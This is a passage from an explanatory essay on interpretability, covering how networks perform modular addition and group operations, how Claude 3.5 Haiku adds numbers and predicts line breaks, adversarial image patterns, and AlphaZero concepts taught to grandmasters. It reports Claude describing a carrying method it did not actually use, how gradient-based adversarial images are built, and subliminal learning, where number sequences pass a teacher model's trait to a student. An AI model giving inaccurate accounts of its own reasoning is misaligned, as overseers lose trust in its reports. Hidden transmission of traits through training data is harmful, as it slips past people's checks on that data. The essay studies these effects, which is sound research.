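| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One of the frequencies in the real network was 14. On that circle, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. A unit that followed this wave would have its highest values for 0, 8 and 105, and its lowest for 4 and 109. Nobody sorts numbers like this, and a researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would see an arbitrary list. But the rule can be written in one line and gives the unit's value for every number.

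Nanda and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs made its error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values from their formulas, the error rose by 3 per cent and accuracy stayed the same. If the waves had only accompanied the real computation, the network should have failed when the researchers removed everything else.

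Unlike a network that computed quus, this one gives the same answers as the rule we know. Only the steps in between are unfamiliar.

### Clock and Pizza

Finding circles in a network's activations does not show how the network uses them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some of these networks used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and Liu's team named Clock. In another kind of network, the team switched off the ability to vary attention (the mechanism that moves information between parts of the input). These networks also arranged the numbers in circles and got every sum right, but they used a different algorithm, which the team named Pizza.

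The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint lies near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the answer is hard to tell. For modulus 7, the score becomes

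score(c) = |cos(π(a − b)/7)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, whereas the Pizza algorithm gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3.

This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart in networks that never made a mistake. When they kept only one circle of the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

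Someone who saw only the circles and the perfect answers could easily have assumed that this was another Clock. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks that fitted neither description. Only about a third of their successful one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a tangled curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

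### Three readings of the same networks

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, in which any two operations combine to make a third. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards are another example, because doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle equivalent to doing them in order.

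Chughtai and colleagues interpreted the networks using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents each operation as a matrix (a square table of numbers). With properly chosen matrices, multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices for two shuffles, multiplies them and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the result. On this view, the rotations in modular addition are a special case. Their evidence looked strong, because two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing what the theory treated as noise did not harm the network's performance.

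In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to each neuron took only a few distinct values. For example, one type of neuron checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position p, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position q to position 5. The combined shuffle therefore moves the card from position 1 to position 5 only if p and q are the same.

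| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if this is p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if this is q | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when p equals q. If p is 4 and q is 2, they add up to 4 and the neuron is active, which rules out every shuffle that moves the first card to position 5. If p is 2 and q is 4, they add up to −4, which the neuron turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The 24 shuffles that move the first card to position 5 form what mathematicians call a coset. Twenty-five checks like this, one for each pair of starting and ending positions, are enough to identify any shuffle.

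The coset account also explains why the matrix formulas fitted so well. Stander and colleagues proved that, for the cosets these networks use, the number that two shuffles share correlates with the result of the matrix formula. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They then tried changes for which the two accounts make different predictions. In 128 networks, they replaced the step that turns negative totals into zero with one that makes them positive. A single neuron could then detect any mismatch between p and q, and the networks' error fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

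*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both teams had found something real but had not explained how the neurons work together. For example, every shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the rotations and reflections, which the matrices describe, while Stander and colleagues had noticed which shuffles send a corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues found the corners themselves in the weights of networks trained on four cards. For five cards, the corresponding shape has five corners and needs four dimensions.

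On this account, the network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, including each corner paired with itself. This explains a puzzling result from the first study, in which networks learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The simplest shape for the first set has 5 corners and needs 25 neurons, while the simplest shape for the second has 10 corners and needs 100.

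Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate particular networks must be. They wrote a program that reads a network's weights, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by more than this difference in the idealised network, the real network must also get it right. A bad explanation would weaken the guarantee but couldn't make it false. They trained 100 networks on five cards. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, and it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. A similar program based on the coset explanation could never guarantee an accuracy above zero.

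The new program couldn't guarantee anything for about half the networks either, even though they answered almost perfectly. Many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of corners were missing. Wu and colleagues accept that a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention that comes out as predicted is therefore weak support for an explanation if other explanations predict the same result.

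All three teams knew the right answer to each of the 14,400 possible inputs, and the networks gave those answers. The teams disagreed about which categories the networks used to reach them. The first team misunderstood a consistent scheme, and correcting its reading for about half the networks took two more rounds of work.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Nobody trained Claude specifically to add. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers used a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) to build an approximate copy of the model out of features that are easier to read. They then tested their findings by changing activations in the original model.

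Claude works on the sum in two ways at once. One group of features estimates that the total is somewhere near 92. Another group works out only that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. People would recognize each half of the method, though schools don't teach children to combine them like this. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them. We therefore can't check an interpretation just by asking the model.

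The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the next item is the year, 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Another was a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Someone who labelled the feature from these texts would probably call it polysemantic. The researchers could identify its role because they had recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9 in the *Polymer* citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as they would expect from their label.

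Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The addition result shows that we can sometimes decode an unfamiliar method that a large model uses, but it doesn't show how often we can do so.

### Measuring a line of text

In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, a language model has to predict where each line will end. Its input is a list of numbers that stand for words and word fragments but don't give their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

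Researchers found that Claude keeps count of the characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that fits almost entirely within six dimensions. Each count is a point on this curve, like a mark on a bent tape measure. If the points were on a straight line, either the activations would have to become very large or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish.

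A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which lets the model detect when the end of the line is near. Several parts of the model do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters remain. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activations for one count with those for another, Claude's prediction of where to break the line changed.

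The researchers had first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that Claude does not represent separately and for straight lines where there were curves. A linear probe can predict the character count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), which would have wrongly suggested that the model represents the count along a straight line. Features learned without labels gave them a better start, but dozens of these seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text wrapped at chosen widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats some of this work on other models, also reports that automatic labels often miss what such features do in counting.

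The label "characters since the last line break" is not quite right. Some of the attention that normally goes to the previous line break can also go to "@@", which appears in records of changes to code, where it may make sense to start counting from it. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary prose, Claude often failed to predict the line break. They tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code or were used as separators. This suggests that Claude counts from whatever usually marks a starting point, a rule that differs from ours but is easy to understand.

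### Gaps in a protein database

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as other language models learn to predict words. It might pick up patterns that biologists have not yet noticed. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a protein model called ESM-2 and compared the features with what biologists already know about each part of a protein. Up to 2,548 features per layer correlated strongly with known concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer.

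Simon and Zou also used features to fill in missing entries in protein databases. Suppose a feature is active at one type of binding site in hundreds of proteins, and also at a place where the database lists nothing. The feature's label might be wrong, as "references to coffee" was. But the database might also be missing a site that the model has correctly identified. Biologists can look for the site by other means, whereas for film reviews we could only ask more people what they think.

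*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features that match known biological concepts with laboratory measurements of mutations that change one amino acid in a protein. The more places at which a mutation reduced the activity of one of these features, the more of its function the protein lost in the laboratory. The SAEs were trained only on natural proteins, without these measurements, so the agreement is good evidence that the features track something in biology. But these features already had names, so the test doesn't show whether we can understand the ones that don't.

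Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found some features that helped to predict a protein's properties but matched no known function. They treat these features as hypotheses about mechanisms that biologists have yet to discover. Experiments may show that such a feature matters before anyone can say what it represents.

### What made these cases easier

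The researchers who studied addition and shuffling could run their networks on every possible input, so no untested example like "coffin" could later overturn a label that had fitted all the others. They also had the mathematics of waves and groups, which people had developed long before for other purposes. Without it, the list 0, 8, 105 would have been much harder to explain.

A small change to the task can remove this second advantage. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examines other calculations in modular arithmetic and predicts that exact analysis will be harder than for addition, because some of them have no known algorithm of the same kind. Those calculations are still well defined, and anyone can check the network's answers, but researchers have no formula to look for in its activations.

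Line length was also convenient to study because the researchers could produce text with any number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that can't easily be described with a number. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested it on four other quantities, including how deeply brackets are nested and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from the current word or symbol. When it had to combine information from different places or extract meaning from the text, the patterns had more dimensions or were incoherent. The models may represent these quantities in a messier way, or researchers may need a different method to see the pattern.

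Sentiment is harder still, because nobody can set the amount of praise in a review to an exact number, and no formula gives the right answer for a sarcastic one. Even with the shuffling networks, the first two teams missed part of the right description, although they knew every correct answer and had well over a century of mathematics to draw on.

Methods for testing an explanation transfer better than methods for finding one. Researchers can build artificial examples, change activations and look for cases where rival explanations make different predictions, all without a mathematical definition of the concept. Proofs of accuracy are harder to transfer because they need a definition of the right answer and a network small enough to analyse.

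The successful cases are also a biased sample of what networks do. In each, people eventually described the scheme using ideas they already had, such as rotation, elimination, rounding and measuring. They could hardly have recognised a scheme that required an idea nobody has had. The networks that arrange numbers along tangled curves might use such a scheme, or they might use an ordinary one that nobody has yet spent enough time looking for.

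## Are the patterns that fool image classifiers real categories?

Image classifiers can also rely on patterns that people can't see. Researchers learned of these patterns from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph still looked the same to people, but the network GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had classified the original as a panda.

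To make such a picture, an attacker calculates for every pixel whether a brighter or darker value would raise the network's score for the wrong class. They then move each pixel a little in that direction and repeat this, keeping every pixel close to its original value. Other networks often make the same mistake on the altered picture, even if they learned from different photographs. This would be surprising if the attack only exploited a defect in one network's weights.

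### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that attacks often work by changing patterns that do help predict the class. The paper defines a "feature" as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. "Pattern" is a safer word because it can't be confused with a direction inside a network.

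Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f(x) measures a pattern in image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The pattern is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful pattern that fails this second test is non-robust.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. The photographs in it are black and white, with 10,000 pixels and brightness from 0 to 255. In photographs of cats, the same half of the pixels average 0.5 levels brighter than usual, and the rest average 0.5 levels darker. In photographs of dogs, these shifts are reversed. Each pixel also varies independently by about 20 levels, so nobody looking at a photograph would notice the pattern.

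A classifier can add up these tiny differences, counting each one as positive if it points towards "cat". The total averages 5,000 for cats and −5,000 for dogs and varies by about 2,000, so its sign gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who shifts every pixel by one level changes the total by 10,000, which turns a typical cat's total into a typical dog's. On the scale above, the pattern's usefulness falls from about 0.93 to −0.93.

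People can understand the rule from its description even though they cannot see this pattern. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the class equally well.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether real photographs contain such patterns. They trained an ordinary classifier, chose a target class for each training picture, and altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. For example, a picture of a dog altered towards "cat" still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat".

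They then trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment, they chose the target classes at random. In the other, the target depended on the true class, so all the dogs might become "cats". They repeated both versions on a selection of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
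|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

With fixed targets, the visible content of the training pictures was misleading, because a network that learned to call dog-shaped things cats would get every ordinary dog wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It had apparently learned something from the small changes that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

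The definition of a non-robust pattern also covers contrived, "grue"-like cases, such as a visible, useful pattern mixed with a useless one that is easy to change. These mixtures can't explain the result, because a network that learned from changes to the useless part would do badly on ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is convincing for explanations that highlight parts of a picture, because people would recognise nothing in the highlighted parts, but less convincing for explanations in words or formulas, which would work well for the invented cats and dogs.

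### What else could explain the result?

The altered pictures might contain faint traces of visible patterns. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust patterns. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible patterns could account for a good part of the original random-target result. With fixed targets it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The original fixed-target score of 43.7 per cent, though lower than the random-target score, is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns.

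Wrong labels can also be informative when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly and kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, the second can learn the link between green and frogs.

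In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that something like this happens in their experiment too. They argue that the new network could do well on ordinary photographs only if what it learned from the first network was useful there. That seems right, but useful patterns can also be visible, like a green background. Wallace's result shows that success after training on wrong labels does not prove that a network has learned invisible patterns, and the fixed-target version is needed to rule out the visible ones.

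Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use useful patterns. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. His attacks fooled the intended network 98.6 per cent of the time and a freshly trained one only 0.8 per cent, compared with 99.6 and 52.1 per cent for a standard attack. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own altered pictures, the new network labelled only 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, because it had learned to link what people see in the pictures with the wrong labels.

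Nakkiran also produced such a bug with a task that contains no fragile patterns. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10 per cent had the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a good classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The trained network had learned to fit the wrong labels too, which made it so sensitive that changes of 0.01 could reverse nearly all its answers.

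Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that useful patterns explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to another cause, the overlapping directions in which a network may store its concepts. Fooling one network is therefore no evidence that a change to an image reflects a real category, but a change that also fools separately trained networks may reflect one.

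### Signal, noise and artefact

Even a pattern that predicts the class may not belong to the thing in the photograph. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that such patterns could be artefacts, regular by-products of the way an instrument or method processes its input, and that researchers had wrongly assumed they must be either signal or noise. A lens flare, for example, shows where a light is and how bright it is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Similarly, the Doppler shift makes the horn of a passing train seem to drop in pitch although the horn itself hasn't changed, and someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed.

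Buckner gives an example from his own life. While he worked in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras elsewhere in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner does not conclude that the invisible patterns are artefacts. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so a bird's plumage that looks dull to us may look vivid to them because of contrasts that are really there. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on what people want from it. A lens flare is usually a flaw, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds in a *Star Trek* film.

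He suggests three ways to investigate a pattern. Researchers can look for its origin, as they did when they traced the checkerboard textures in early computer-generated images to the step size of one operation in the network. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They can also intervene and see what changes, since medicine that stopped the aura would not change the forest. For a photograph, they can change the scene or the camera. If the pattern changes with the animal's fur, it carries information about the fur, but if it changes only with the lens, it is probably an artefact.

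Calling something an artefact doesn't make it unintelligible. People understand lens flares very well, precisely because they know how lenses produce them.

### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Scientists often use networks on data they don't yet understand, so they may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar pattern is an artefact. Machine-learning researchers say a network has a Clever Hans problem when it does well on its test data by using a clue that fails elsewhere. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using something that holds across all the data but for which no researcher has a concept.

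His best illustration is SciNet, a network that learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. It had to compress its data into three units. One came to track how quickly friction damps the swing, another tracked the strength of the restoring force, and the third was hardly active. The researchers could identify the first two because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. If a unit had tracked a quantity that no physicist had defined, its values would have been just as regular, but nobody would have known what to plot them against.

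Such a unit would represent a machine-only concept, which people might still learn. Boge mentions Rydberg's formula for the light that atoms emit, which came before the concepts Niels Bohr used in his model of the atom. For some time, physicists could predict the lines in a spectrum without knowing why the lines fell where they did.

Boge is much less impressed by adversarial examples. He thinks that current networks have only "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like a concept in one task but lack its connections to other concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive wearing a tiny bit of make-up, he says, we would think that something had gone wrong with the officer's ability to recognise people, not that the officer had alien concepts.

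The comparison holds only if the change is as small for the network as it is for us. In the invented example, shifting each pixel by one level reverses the pattern that the classifier measures, so the change is closer to a different face than to make-up. Boge's other evidence is harder to explain this way. Simulated snow can make a classifier fail, but heavier snow, which hides more of the object, doesn't generally cause more failures. That suggests the classifier uses a rule that breaks down on unfamiliar pictures, and Nakkiran's results show that such breakdowns are common.

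### Can people sense the patterns?

Psychologists have tested the common assumption that people cannot make sense of these patterns. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 computer-generated pictures that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. For each picture, participants had to guess which of two labels the network had given. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance. In a harder version, the wrong option was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob, and 91 per cent of participants still picked its first choice more than half the time.

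People who chose the same labels as the networks for adversarial images may have relied on simple clues. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues argued that participants were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement with the networks fell to near chance.

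These pictures also had visible shapes and textures. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they point out that this may be due to the limits of our eyesight rather than our concepts. Some of the changes are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so a person looking at the screen receives no information about them.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested changes that were much closer to invisible. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each altered picture briefly and had to choose between its true class and the class the attack aimed at. As a control, the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, which mostly removes its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the real attack, by an average of about two-thirds of a standard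 deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). But these changes were fairly large, at up to 32 levels per pixel, and might have caused mistakes simply by hiding important parts of the picture.

In a later experiment, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. For example, one version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture. When no pixel differed from the original by more than 2 levels out of 255, they chose the version the attack predicted 52 per cent of the time (d = 0.18). A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

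This is good evidence that human vision responds to some of these patterns, though very weakly. A two-point advantage over guessing is too small to predict how a classifier will label an image. Part of the effect may also come from faint outlines, which people would easily understand if the outlines were stronger. In a separate comparison, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people preferred attacks made with a type of network that relies more on shape, and those attacks altered the edges of objects more.

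### Patterns that only some networks can use

The invisible, non-robust patterns are also less useful to some networks than to others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built pictures that contained mainly the non-robust patterns from a classifier trained with labels. They trained networks on these pictures in four ways, one using labels and three using the pictures alone, for example by having the network fill in missing patches. They then used linear probes to sort pictures by class, and divided each probe's accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained on ordinary photographs. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the result was 30.7% for non-robust patterns and 79.1% for robust ones.

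Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one training method, and that only patterns that help with every method are truly useful. This standard is demanding, because a network that fills in missing patches gains little from a pattern that barely affects any pixel, even if the pattern predicts the class very well. Their result shows that non-robust patterns help fewer networks than visible patterns do, but it doesn't show that non-robust patterns are absent from photographs.

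*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that revealed an even narrower regularity. For instance, the researchers told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and it sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when the two models had closely related starting weights. The sequences conveyed nothing about cats to people or to unrelated models.

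The student's training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

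A regularity doesn't have to be useful to every network to count as a category, just as a colour doesn't have to be visible to every animal. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues found are good candidates because they help classifiers sort ordinary photographs. A classifier that relies on them doesn't follow our rule for "cat", even if it gives the same answers on every unaltered photograph. Nakkiran's attacks don't qualify because they match nothing that helps sort ordinary photographs.

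The number sequences are less clearly a real category. Training on them changes the student's weights in a way that happens to favour cats, which could occur even if neither model has a category of cat-like numbers. To show that a model has one, researchers would need to show that it can distinguish new sequences generated by a teacher that favours cats from other sequences, and that it uses the difference.

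## Can people learn a model's concepts?

People learn many concepts from examples before anyone gives them a definition. They might learn a model's concept in the same way, even if no existing word fits it. In the best-known test of this idea, four chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues first looked for concepts to teach them that were useful, new to people and learnable from a handful of positions.

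### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They looked for concepts that motivate a plan several moves long. AlphaZero's network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. For each starting position, the search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

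If a concept explains the preference, activations along the preferred line should point further in the concept's direction than activations along a rejected line. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a rejected one, and v the direction. The researchers solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries of v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small makes most entries zero, so the vector is sparse. The conditions need a minimum gap between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy them all.

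An invented layer of three neurons, with a minimum gap of 1, shows how this works.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| After two moves | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |

For the first row alone, the smallest solution is (0, 0, 0.5), which uses only the third neuron. That fails in the second row, where the third neuron is lower in the preferred line. The smallest vector that works for both rows is (0.6, 0, 0.2), which gives no weight to the second neuron. With this vector, both preferred positions score 2.6 and both rejected ones score 1.6.

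Each further comparison eliminates more directions, so Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branched off later in the plan. When the point of a plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

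A vector found this way might represent only the position it came from, or a concept that every chess player already knows. To make finding new concepts more likely, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a weaker version of the network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in training, which chose the finished network's top move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's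 games.

Students that studied prototypes learned faster. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. They also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so studying prototypes seems to have given them some general chess skill as well. This teaching stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

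The second filter concerned novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations, they calculated a list of basic directions and tried to rebuild the concept's vector as a weighted sum of the first k directions in the list:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

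A separate measurement gives some reason to expect new concepts in AlphaZero's games. In the network's 19th layer, activations from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the human positions were slightly more varied as raw input. But the filter is based on what people play, and grandmasters may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game. Schut and colleagues also accept that a concept can pass the filter and still be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

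### Four grandmasters

The four players rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Each player first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw names for the concepts or learned which puzzles belonged together.

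| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, scores improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, since this mix of rises, ties and falls implies at least 0.3, but the gain would probably still be statistically significant. Much of the gain came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the scores rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

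One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. If the pawn had stayed on h7, White would be losing after the same sacrifice.

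In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for strategic ends, often by improving where the pieces stand, but they admit that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. They found links between the concept's vector and those for controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept.

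### Did the players grasp the concepts?

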